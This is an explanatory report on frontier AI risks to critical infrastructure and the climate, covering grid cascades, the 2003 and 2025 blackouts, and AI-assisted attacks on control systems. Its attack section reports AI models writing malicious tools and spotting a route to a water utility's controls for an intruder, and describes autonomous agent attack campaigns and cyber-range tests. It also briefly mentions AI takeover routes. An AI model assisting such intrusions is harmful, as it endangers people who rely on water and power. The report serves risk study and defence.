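# Frontier AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure and the Climate

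## What frontier, extreme and systemic risks from AI are

Artificial intelligence (AI) can damage critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, telecoms, health care and payments whose failure would endanger many people or the economy. It can also add to climate change. AI models can help attackers break into the computers that run a water plant or a substation. The data centres that train and run AI draw so much electricity that a sudden change in their consumption can disturb the grid. Hospitals, banks and utilities that depend on the same few AI suppliers can lose service at once. Producing the electricity and chips that AI uses releases carbon dioxide, and AI also raises or lowers emissions elsewhere in the economy by changing what other activities cost.

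Researchers understand AI's risks to critical infrastructure and the climate less well than the two risks that dominate discussion of advanced systems, which are AI help with biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. Writers apply the terms "frontier", "extreme" and "systemic" to all of these risks, often loosely, and "systemic" has at least three current definitions.

### Frontier AI and extreme risk

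Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, programming and analysing images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, uses nearly the same definition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, also includes agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, and robots that run on frontier models. It sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. On this view, what counts as frontier AI depends on both the model and the tools and permissions people give it.

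A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. An extreme risk is a possible event of very large harm, usually one that experts judge unlikely in any one year. Suppose an event has a 1% chance each year and would cost $100 billion. Its expected cost is $1 billion a year, the same as a routine annual loss of that amount. Society can budget for the routine loss, but the single event may exhaust repair crews, spare parts and insurers at once. If the years are independent, the probability of at least one such event in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for larger harms, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. A long regional blackout could be extreme without being catastrophic in that sense.

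### Two older words with a new legal meaning

"Systemic risk" began as a phrase in banking policy. Gerald Dwyer, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, searched the economics literature and found no title that used the phrase before 1994 (*What is systemic risk anyway*, 2009). He compared several definitions, which disagree about what goes wrong. The Group of Ten, a forum of large economies, defined it in 2001 as the risk that an event destroys value or confidence in a substantial part of the financial system, badly enough to hurt the real economy. Dwyer objected that an earthquake or a coup would qualify under this definition. George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott defined it in 2003 as the risk of breakdowns in an entire system, rather than in individual parts, with most of the parts moving together. Darryll Hendricks described a shift to a much worse equilibrium that feedback makes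 hard to reverse. Dwyer preferred Kaufman and Scott's definition because it separates the breakdown from its cause.

The International Monetary Fund and two other international bodies later drafted a definition for the G20 governments, as Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance* reported. The International Association of Deposit Insurers' *Systemic Risk* gives the full wording: a disruption to financial services, arising from damage to all or part of the financial system, that could seriously harm the real economy. A textbook chapter, *Systemic Risk and the Financial System*, sets out a "domino" model and a "tsunami" model of how this happens. The domino model corresponds to what engineers call a cascading failure, in which one failure overloads or disables other parts, which then fail too. The tsunami model is closer to a common-cause failure, in which several systems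 fail at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw.

European lawmakers gave the phrase a different meaning in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
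- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, the sequence of companies that build on a model and sell the results.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) summarises systemic risk as large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with equivalent impact. Developers of models classed as posing this risk have extra legal duties.

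Under the EU definition, a model that helped one group release a pathogen would pose a systemic risk even if no connected system collapsed. In finance, the textbook case of systemic risk is a bank failure that causes ten other banks to fail through ordinary loans, with no AI model involved. The EU and financial meanings are closest in *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage of the Act that is also in the European Commission's edition. Its examples include disruption of critical sectors, interference with critical infrastructure, and a chain reaction that affects up to an entire city.

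The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) uses a third meaning, in which systemic risks come from widespread deployment and the changes it brings to behaviour, organisations and society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". This is nearly the opposite of the EU's first condition. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a water utility can count as a systemic risk in EU law, but the report classifies cyberattacks as malicious use.

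The financial sense of systemic risk explains more about infrastructure than the EU definition does. The EU definition fits the start of an AI-assisted attack, which depends on what a model can do, but the size of the harm depends on how far the failure spreads through connected systems. The EU definition fits data centres badly because a data centre running old models, or no AI at all, would disturb the grid in the same way if it drew the same power and disconnected at the same moment. A failure at a shared supplier clearly fits the tsunami model, although the EU's criterion of reach also captures part of it.

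Neither sense fits the climate well. Emissions accumulate gradually, without any collapse, and they depend less on what a model can do than on how much computing people buy and the carbon intensity of the electricity (the carbon dioxide emitted per unit generated). They also depend on the rebound effect, the extra consumption that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper to use. The deployment-based meaning is the closest of the three. A working definition that covers every case is a risk of harm to a whole society, economy or connected system, beyond harm to its individual parts.

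### How classifications have treated infrastructure and climate

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), published shortly after the AI Act, was the first systematic attempt to list AI's systemic risks from the academic literature. It used the EU definition of systemic risk. Three reviewers screened 1,452 unique documents from three databases and kept 86. From these, the team identified 50 sources of risk and 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power (political, economic and military), security, and warfare.

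This list has a category for the environment but none for infrastructure, which appears mainly among the sources of risk. Those sources include dependence on particular providers, common platforms that become central points of failure, overreliance on AI in critical sectors, and network connections that let a fault cascade. Uuk and colleagues recorded what academics had written without judging whether it was plausible. They also worked from a rapid first reading of papers, many of which had not been peer reviewed. The taxonomy is good evidence of what worried researchers up to 2024, but not of how likely each harm is.

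Later lists moved in the opposite direction on both subjects. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as Chin notes, names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on a similar set. They usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability meant to trigger specified safeguards. Such thresholds are hard to write for electricity demand or emissions, because no test of a model's abilities can measure them. Chin, however, kept environmental risk as one of six potentially catastrophic risks.

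In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and list only two systemic risks, those to labour markets and human autonomy. The 2025 edition also covered environmental impacts, bias, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This narrower scope does not mean the report found the environmental harm to be small.

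The newest of these classifications, from the World Internet Conference in November 2026, has five areas. Unlike the earlier ones, it includes infrastructure, under "Critical System Risks", which the conference's experts put among the three areas where real harm is already evident. None of the five areas is environmental. The definition of critical system risks covers AI embedded in infrastructure and public services, so it excludes a data centre that disrupts the grid only through its electricity demand.

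### How grids and control systems work

A power grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generators must produce at every moment what customers use plus what the lines lose as heat. Any imbalance changes the grid frequency, the rate at which alternating current cycles, which is normally 60 times a second (60 Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. In most conventional power stations, a turbine spins a heavy generator in step with that frequency. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning machines give up energy to cover the shortfall and slow down, so the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and it rises. The initial rate of change is roughly f × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S), where f is the normal frequency, ΔP the imbalance, S the total rating of the connected generators, and H the number of seconds they could supply full output from their rotation alone. On a 60 Hz grid with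 100 gigawatts of generators and an H of 4 seconds, a sudden loss of 2 gigawatts of supply initially lowers the frequency by 0.15 Hz per second. Automatic controls on the turbines adjust output within seconds, batteries can act faster, and grid operators call on reserves over the following minutes. If the frequency falls too far, relays cut off blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running, and some generators may disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage. Load loss, a sudden drop in demand when large users disconnect, raises the frequency in the same way. Grid operators therefore care about ride-through, the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief disturbance.

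Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and networks that control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. Much of the direct switching is done by programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that operate pumps, valves, breakers and similar equipment. A PLC reads its sensors, runs its program on the readings and sets its outputs, often repeating this cycle many times a second. At a water tower, the program might start a pump when the level drops below two metres and stop it above five. Control room staff watch the readings on screens, change the targets and override the program when needed. A wrong command can burst a pipe or cut off a town's supply, so engineers add relief valves, separate safety controllers and manual switches. The equipment often stays in service for decades, and owners can rarely stop a plant to update its software, so known flaws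 last longer than they would in an office. AI can affect OT when an intruder uses a model to prepare an attack, or when an owner lets a model advise the operators or adjust the targets itself.

### Why the evidence is thin

Engineers have studied blackouts and equipment failures for decades, but how much AI adds to existing dangers is uncertain. Specialists call this added danger marginal risk.

There are few past cases from which to estimate it. The World Internet Conference cites a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, that recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Software compiles these records from media reports, so the totals can rise because of greater press attention as well as greater harm. Many of the entries concern deepfake fraud, impersonation and false content,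 which do not help estimate the chance of a month-long blackout. The 1%-a-year event described above would be absent from a 30-year record about three times out of four, so its absence is weak evidence that the risk is low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait.

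Responsibility is also scattered. A disturbance that begins at a data centre can involve the company that runs the building, the AI developer that schedules the computing, the local utility and the operator of the wider grid, and each may hold only part of the record. Uuk and colleagues found the same difficulty in the literature, where harm from interacting components is hard to trace to any one of them. They also concluded that systemic risks from AI tend to build up slowly, as climate change does, rather than appear suddenly. Emissions fit this pattern well because carbon dioxide from a gas turbine beside a data centre mixes with emissions from other sources and does its damage over decades. Grid failures fit it poorly because they can unfold in seconds, although the dependence that makes them possible may have grown for years.

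Companies hold much of the remaining evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves, and utilities have security reasons to do the same. Even the UK government's AI Security Institute, which treats overreliance on AI in energy grids and telecoms as a research priority, acknowledges in *Navigating the uncharted* that it lacks reliable data on how and why different sectors use advanced AI, and to what effect. The World Internet Conference assessed the preparedness of 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

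Because there is so little to count, it helps to sort the routes to harm by how they work. Chin characterises AI risks along seven dimensions, including intent. Pace is not one of them, but it matters as much here, because grid controls must respond within seconds while climate policy can respond over decades. "Accidental" in the table covers both mishaps and side effects that people foresee and accept, such as emissions.

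| Route to harm | Sudden or gradual | Deliberate or accidental |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on power or water control systems | Sudden | Deliberate |
| Data centres that disconnect or change their demand together | Sudden | Accidental |
| Errors by AI systems that help run infrastructure | Usually sudden, after reliance has grown gradually | Accidental |
| Failure of an AI or cloud supplier that many organisations share | Sudden | Accidental, or deliberate if an attacker causes it |
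| Emissions from AI's electricity and hardware | Gradual | Accidental |
| AI's effects on emissions in other industries | Gradual | Accidental |

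## How one failure spreads through connected infrastructure

The condition of the surrounding networks mainly determines how far a failure at one substation or data centre spreads. Official investigations of two large blackouts, in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, trace how the failures spread almost second by second.

### Overload inside one network

Electricity divides among all the lines available to it, with less current on the lines that oppose it more. When one line goes out of service, its flow moves to the others almost at once and heats them. The hot wires expand and sag, and a wire that sags far enough can short-circuit on a tree. Relays at the ends of each line measure current and voltage, and they disconnect, or "trip", the line when the readings match those of a short circuit. This protects the equipment but puts still more flow on the remaining lines.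 Generators also disconnect if voltage or frequency leaves a safe range.

### The branching model

A branching process leaves out all of this physics and only counts failures. Each failure causes a random number of further failures in the next generation, and the average of that number is λ. One initial failure causes λ others on average, those cause λ², and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total is:

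1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − λ)

If each failure directly causes fewer than one further failure on average, the outages always die out eventually, as *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) explains. If the average is above one, some cascades keep growing until there is no more of the network left to fail. The table uses a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events, for the number of failures that each failure directly causes.

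| λ | Expected total failures | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that the first failure causes no others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 1,000 | 37% |

Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99, a 10% increase, multiplies the expected damage by ten but hardly changes the typical outcome. At λ = 0.99, more than a third of initial failures still cause no further failures, so a few very large cascades account for most of the average.

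Statisticians call this a heavy tail. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) gives the probability of a cascade of s failures as roughly proportional to s^(−τ) × exp(−s/s\*). In the simplest version τ is 1.5, so a cascade of 100 failures is about 32 times rarer than one of 10. The probability declines this slowly until around s\*, where the exponential term makes it fall much faster. That cutoff is about 190 failures at λ = 0.9 and about 20,000 at λ = 0.99. A utility near λ = 1 could therefore record small outages for years and learn little about its worst case.

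Grids normally run well below that point. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) analysed 10,942 automatic line outages that a North American utility recorded over 14 years. It grouped outages less than an hour apart into one cascade, and started a new generation within the cascade whenever the gap exceeded a minute. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84% ended with the first generation. The average λ was 0.28, which implies about 1.4 outages in total for each initial one. λ was 0.55 in weather-related cascades and 0.13 in the rest. Part of that difference is probably spurious, because a storm can bring down several lines independently and this method counts the later ones as propagation.

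### Where the model misleads

The 14-year average of λ is a poor guide to a single afternoon when the grid is under stress, because λ rises as lines heat up and reserves run down. The model also counts failed components rather than customers who lose power, and losing ten lines may leave every customer connected while losing one substation may cut off a city. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) points out that the next component to fail may be far away, because power reroutes over long distances. The paper uses many simulated cascades to build a separate graph of which outages tend to follow which, and identifies critical components from that graph.

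The formula also assumes that a cascade starts with a single failure. In the records that Dobson and colleagues studied, 12% of initial events disconnected more than one line. If lines failed independently, at most 0.2% of events would have begun with two outages, but 8.4% did. Most of those pairs of lines met at a substation, so one fault there had probably disconnected both. A common-cause failure can start a cascade in several places at once, and a fault in shared software or at a shared supplier could do the same over a much wider area.

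### North America, August 2003

The 2003 blackout combined a common cause with a cascade. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), 14 August was a fairly typical summer day in Ohio. At 13:31 a 597-megawatt (MW) generating unit on Lake Erie shut down, and lines into the Cleveland area had to carry more imported power. Around 14:14 the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, the local utility, and the operators did not realise for over an hour. The regional coordinator, MISO, had also lost its early warning. To fix a data problem, an analyst had turned off the automatic trigger for the program that estimates the state of the grid, then gone to lunch after forgetting to turn it back on.

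At 15:05 a major line, Harding-Chamberlin, short-circuited on a tree while carrying only 44% of its rated load. A second line hit a tree at 15:32, and more than 1,200 megavolt-amperes (roughly, megawatts) had to flow to Cleveland by other routes. A third line did the same at 15:41. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall under all three lines.

The displaced flow overloaded the lower-voltage lines, and sixteen of them eventually failed. At 16:05:57 another major line, Sammis-Star, tripped at more than 120% of its rating, although nothing had touched it. Its protective relay disconnected it because high current and low voltage together produced the same reading as a distant short circuit. The Task Force regarded this as the turning point. Relays with similar settings then tripped other overloaded lines across Ohio and Michigan. With those paths gone, power surged counter-clockwise around Lake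 Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, towards customers still connected in Michigan and Ohio, tripping lines along the way. The north-east separated from the rest of the eastern grid with too little generation to meet its own demand. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down. The spread from Ohio to the Atlantic coast took about seven minutes, compared with 36 minutes for the first three line failures.

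The blackout cut power to about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the US cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. The investigators concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 2.4% of the demand later lost, could have averted the blackout if done before the Sammis-Star line tripped.

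### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with voltage that was too high, and overloaded lines played little part in it. Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering energy. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which pushes voltage up. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it and bring voltage down.

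On 28 April 2025, shortly after noon in Spain, power and frequency began to swing back and forth across the European grid. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by switching in extra lines and reducing the flow between the two countries. Those steps worked, but they left Spanish lines more lightly loaded, and voltage rose within its permitted range. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, sets out what followed:

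- At 12:32:57 a transformer in the Granada area tripped on overvoltage and disconnected 355 MW of wind and solar generation. Those plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again.
- At 12:33:16 plants in Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnected, and a second later so did another 928 MW across five provinces. Each loss raised the voltage for the plants still running.
- At 12:33:19 the frequency was falling and the peninsula was slipping out of step with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later, protective devices opened the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco.

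Spain had lost 2.5 gigawatts of generation by 12:33:18, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). ENTSO-E's preliminary chronology (2025) puts the collapse of the whole system at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first trip.

Both countries' automatic defences cut off blocks of customers as designed when the frequency fell, but they could not stop an overvoltage. Shedding demand corrects a shortage of generation, but it also leaves lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage. It was therefore of little use in Spain, although it could have prevented the Ohio blackout. A sudden disconnection of data centres also raises voltage in this way.

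The expert panel found no single root cause. Many Spanish wind and solar plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond to changes in voltage. Some conventional plants did not supply the voltage control that the rules required. Staff switched the shunt reactors by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Spain also allowed voltages up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, close to the level at which generators disconnect. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) divides the event into voltage failures, which stayed mostly within the peninsula, and later frequency failures, whose effects instruments detected across continental Europe.

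Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity demand, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively, according to Digital Substation's account of the final report. About 55 million people live in the affected regions. Operators had restored the Portuguese transmission grid by 00:22 and the Spanish one by about 04:00 the next morning, Spanish time.

### From power to telecoms, water and payments

Other services failed more slowly, because many have batteries or generators. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how power failures reach the internet, reports that data centres in Spain and Portugal kept running on backup power. But traffic at four major internet exchange points, where networks hand data to one another, fell by 33–70%, and networks in Morocco and Angola that route through Iberia were also disrupted. Mobile service was at its worst around 18:00 UTC, more than seven hours after the collapse.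 By then, batteries had run out and 50–100% of users in many areas were offline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency*. Bluefield Research's *Spain’s Blackouts Strain Water Utilities* (2025) reports that water utilities had interruptions and lost pressure, and recovered at different speeds depending on their backup systems. Trains and payment systems stopped, according to *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM.

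The dependence also runs back towards power. Grid operators need telecoms to read distant instruments and direct repair crews, many power stations need water for cooling, and a supplier that cannot take payments may stop delivering diesel for backup generators. The branching model can include these links. Suppose that each power failure causes on average 0.5 further power failures and 0.4 telecoms failures, and that each telecoms failure does the reverse. Either network alone would have an expected total of 2 failures. Joined together, each failure causes 0.9 others, and the expected total is 10. (If the numbers differ between networks, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of averages takes the place of λ.)

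These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has good measurements of the links. *SPARC* describes the interdependence of grids and the internet as unmeasured, because different research communities hold the two sets of data. A constant λ also misses the thresholds that backup batteries create. A mobile mast with four hours of backup keeps running through a three-hour blackout but fails during a ten-hour one. How far a failure spreads therefore depends partly on how quickly power is restored.

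### What stops a cascade

Spare capacity is the first defence. Operators plan under the N−1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, transformer or generator, without overloading the rest. They simulate each possible loss and adjust generation and flows until every case is safe. After a real loss, they must repeat this process for the weakened grid, and the North American standard in 2003 gave them 30 minutes to do so. FirstEnergy's grid was no longer N−1 secure after the first line failed at 15:05, and the second line failed 26 minutes later. FirstEnergy did not routinely run these simulations and did not know the first line had failed. The rule also gives limited protection when one event removes several elements, as about one in eight events did in the line records from Dobson and colleagues.

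Distance and dense networks also help contain a failure. In 2003 the surges weakened as they travelled, and the high-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed them. Where lines tripped, they separated stable areas from unstable ones, a process engineers call islanding. An island keeps its power only if its generation matches its demand, or it sheds demand quickly enough to restore the balance. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces kept their power this way, and western New York kept serving about half of its demand. In 2025 the separation at the French border protected the rest of Europe, but the Iberian Peninsula could not balance its own generation and demand.

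Restarting a grid from zero power is hard because most power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A few, often hydroelectric, have "black-start" equipment that lets them start without outside power. Operators use one of these stations to energise a nearby line, connect a small block of customers to steady the supply, and then add other power stations and customers while keeping supply and demand balanced. This creates separately powered areas, called islands, which operators join after matching their frequency, voltage and timing.

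Spain also had help from its neighbours. ENTSO-E found that a line from France was live again 11 minutes after the collapse, and the link with Morocco by 13:04. By 15:30 eight black-start islands were running in Spain, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's two black-start plants failed at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, and a line from Spain sped up the restoration from 18:36. Restoring power would have taken longer if the neighbours had been blacked out too. *Surfing the Wave* (Stockton, 2025), a study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, suggests that advanced batteries spread across the grid may eventually help with restarts, if attackers cannot disable them all through a shared flaw.

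### Could several crises combine into a catastrophe?

A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales, argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, including cyberattacks on infrastructure, accidents, disinformation and rising inequality, and that these harms will make one another much worse. Bales argues that the combined harm could then cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

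Bales's argument depends mostly on its second step, the claim that some harms weaken society's general ability to respond to others. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state, wealthy elites may be too insulated to act, and disinformation makes agreement harder. Crises also tie up staff and money. During Covid, the British health system at times had little spare capacity. Similarly, one infrastructure disaster may tie up the repair crews, replacement transformers and emergency funds needed for the next. Two independent crises that each have a 1% chance per year would coincide in about one year in 10,000. If the first raised the chance of the second to 20%, they would coincide in about one year in 500.

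Recovery from these blackouts was quick, however. The 2003 blackout was over within days for most people. For the Iberian one, *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared daily deaths with the number a model predicted without the blackout. It estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over the day of the blackout and the next two (95% credible interval 28 to 300), far more than the seven officially confirmed there. It found no clear excess in Portugal. Over the full week, the excess in Spain was no longer detectable, with an estimate of 72 and an interval from −202 to 319. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths over three days, with an interval that included zero. Several hundred deaths would be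 a serious disaster, but 55 million people lost power and their society was working again within about a day.

This record is good evidence about short blackouts with intact equipment and working neighbours. It is weaker evidence about the case that worries Bales, because Spain could draw power from France and Morocco, most of the eastern North American grid stayed on in 2003, and the Iberian weather was mild. Societies also learn from failures, and Bales accepts that a dramatic accident could lead to regulation that prevents other harms. He argues only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, and calls his routes from interacting harms to existential catastrophe speculative. Those routes involve extreme concentration of power, gradual loss of human control and AI takeover, so a blackout would contribute mainly by weakening the institutions that might resist them. The Iberian blackout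 shows that failures interact across services, but it is little evidence that a severe disaster would become permanent. It is still unclear how much spare repair capacity would remain if several regions needed it at once.

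## AI-assisted attacks on industrial control systems

An attacker who controls a pump or a breaker can deliberately cause the first failure in a cascade. Newsday lists European cases that Western officials link to Russia or its proxies. A 2024 attack on a Danish water utility left some houses without water, a hack in April 2025 affected the flow from a Norwegian dam, and coordinated attacks in December 2025 hit Polish plants that supply heat to almost 500,000 customers. Such events are still rare. The security company Waterfall counted 57 cyberattacks with physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*.

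It is hard for the victim of an attack to tell what role AI played in it. A script found on a utility's computer usually carries no reliable sign of whether a person or a model wrote it, so investigators depend on recovering the attacker's files or on AI companies' records. None of the 2026 incidents in the table involved both confirmed AI use and a physical effect.

| Incident | Did the attackers use AI? | Physical effect |
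|---|---|---|
| Monterrey-area water utility, early 2026 | Yes, established from recovered files | None found |
| Government bodies and energy companies, July 2026 | Yes, according to press reports | None reported |
| Scripts aimed at Siemens PLCs in the US, August 2026 | Yes, according to five US agencies | None reported |
| US water systems, July and August 2026 | Suspected by some, without public evidence | Pressure changes, boil-water notices, brief loss of service, sewage floods |
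| UK power plant, July 2026 | No public evidence | Four-day shutdown of a small generator |

### The Monterrey water utility

The best-documented case began as data theft. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into nine Mexican government bodies. The security company Gambit recovered many of the campaign's files, and Dragos, an industrial security company, analysed those concerning the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 items, mostly AI-generated malicious scripts. Anthropic's Claude handled the planning and wrote and refined the intruder's tools, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote up the results in Spanish.

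An intruder in a utility's office network was looking only for data to steal until Claude found a server that linked that network to the industrial side, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). Claude identified the server as a route towards the control systems and rated it a valuable target, although nobody had told it anything about industrial equipment. The attempts to get through the server failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

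AI mainly saved the intruder time. Dragos estimates that Claude did in hours the tool-building that would traditionally take days or weeks, and it found the industrial link within hours of gaining access to the office network. The techniques were already public. Dragos concludes that current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, but make those systems more visible to intruders already in the office network. Dragos sells network monitoring to industrial companies, so it has a commercial interest in saying that prevention alone is becoming less effective. Its finding that AI added no new industrial capability is more credible because it runs against that interest.

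Attackers gave AI more independence in a campaign in early July 2026, according to press reports summarised by the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS in *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026). They reportedly used a framework of open-source AI agents, with up to eight doing separate jobs, to break into government email systems, a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies. The agents stole data and login details, but CBINEWS does not report that they reached any control system.

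### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs in the United States. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), lists the main targets as critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The agencies assess that the attackers are conducting reconnaissance and preparing for later disruption. They describe no physical effects and do not say how many sites were affected.

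The advisory treats AI use as established, but its main text does not explain how the agencies know that a model wrote the scripts. They may have intelligence they cannot publish. They also write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build working tools against industrial systems. Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, went further in an interview for *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). He called the reported activity the first half of an operation to cause physical effects and said that the second half takes little effort once the first is done. That is true if the attacker only wants to stop a pump, but destroying equipment also requires knowing which settings it cannot survive, and access to a controller does not always reveal them.

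### Water systems and a power plant in summer 2026

Evidence of AI use is weakest for the attacks with the clearest physical effects. In late July 2026, attackers targeted the control equipment of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, according to state officials cited in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026). By early August, at least a dozen states had reported similar attacks. Officials suspected hackers backed by Iran, according to sources cited in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*.

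*Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation. The attackers locked operators out by changing passwords and temporarily left them unable to monitor their systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that some utilities had to suspend water service briefly or deal with sewage floods. On 4 August, ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) found no widespread disruption to water supply or treatment. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, so even 150 successful intrusions would have affected only about one in a thousand.

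CBINEWS wrote on 17 August that there was no evidence of AI use in these attacks. The Siemens warning came two days later. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, noted that the scripts targeted a type of device that had played a key role in the water attacks, but the advisory does not say that anyone used the scripts in those attacks. The overlap in devices justifies suspicion, though the article's headline is stronger than the public evidence supports.

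Even less is known about the British case. Hackers with links to Iran reportedly shut down a power plant for four days in July. The Telegraph broke the story on 22 August. Other newspapers relied largely on its report, and officials released almost no information, as SecurityWeek noted. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) quotes a brief government statement that described a "small-scale energy generator" and denied any risk to the wider energy system. The denial is plausible because the N−1 rule requires the grid to withstand the loss of even a large generator.

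Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that he had medium confidence that the same group carried out the British and American attacks. He also noted that the type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether AI contributed.

### The simulated industrial plant

Tests can show what a model does on its own, which is rarely clear from real incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted vulnerabilities. Two of these are "The Last Ones", which imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to defeat, and "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system and takes seven. The model plans and acts without human help, up to a limit on the number of tokens (small pieces of text) it reads and writes.

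Models did badly on the industrial range at first. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that the most recent ones completed 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps on average, and never more than three. Models did much better on the corporate range, where the average with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the token budget to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and doing so takes money but no technical skill.

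OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed to complete the industrial range, which no model had completed at that point, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The first completions came in May 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

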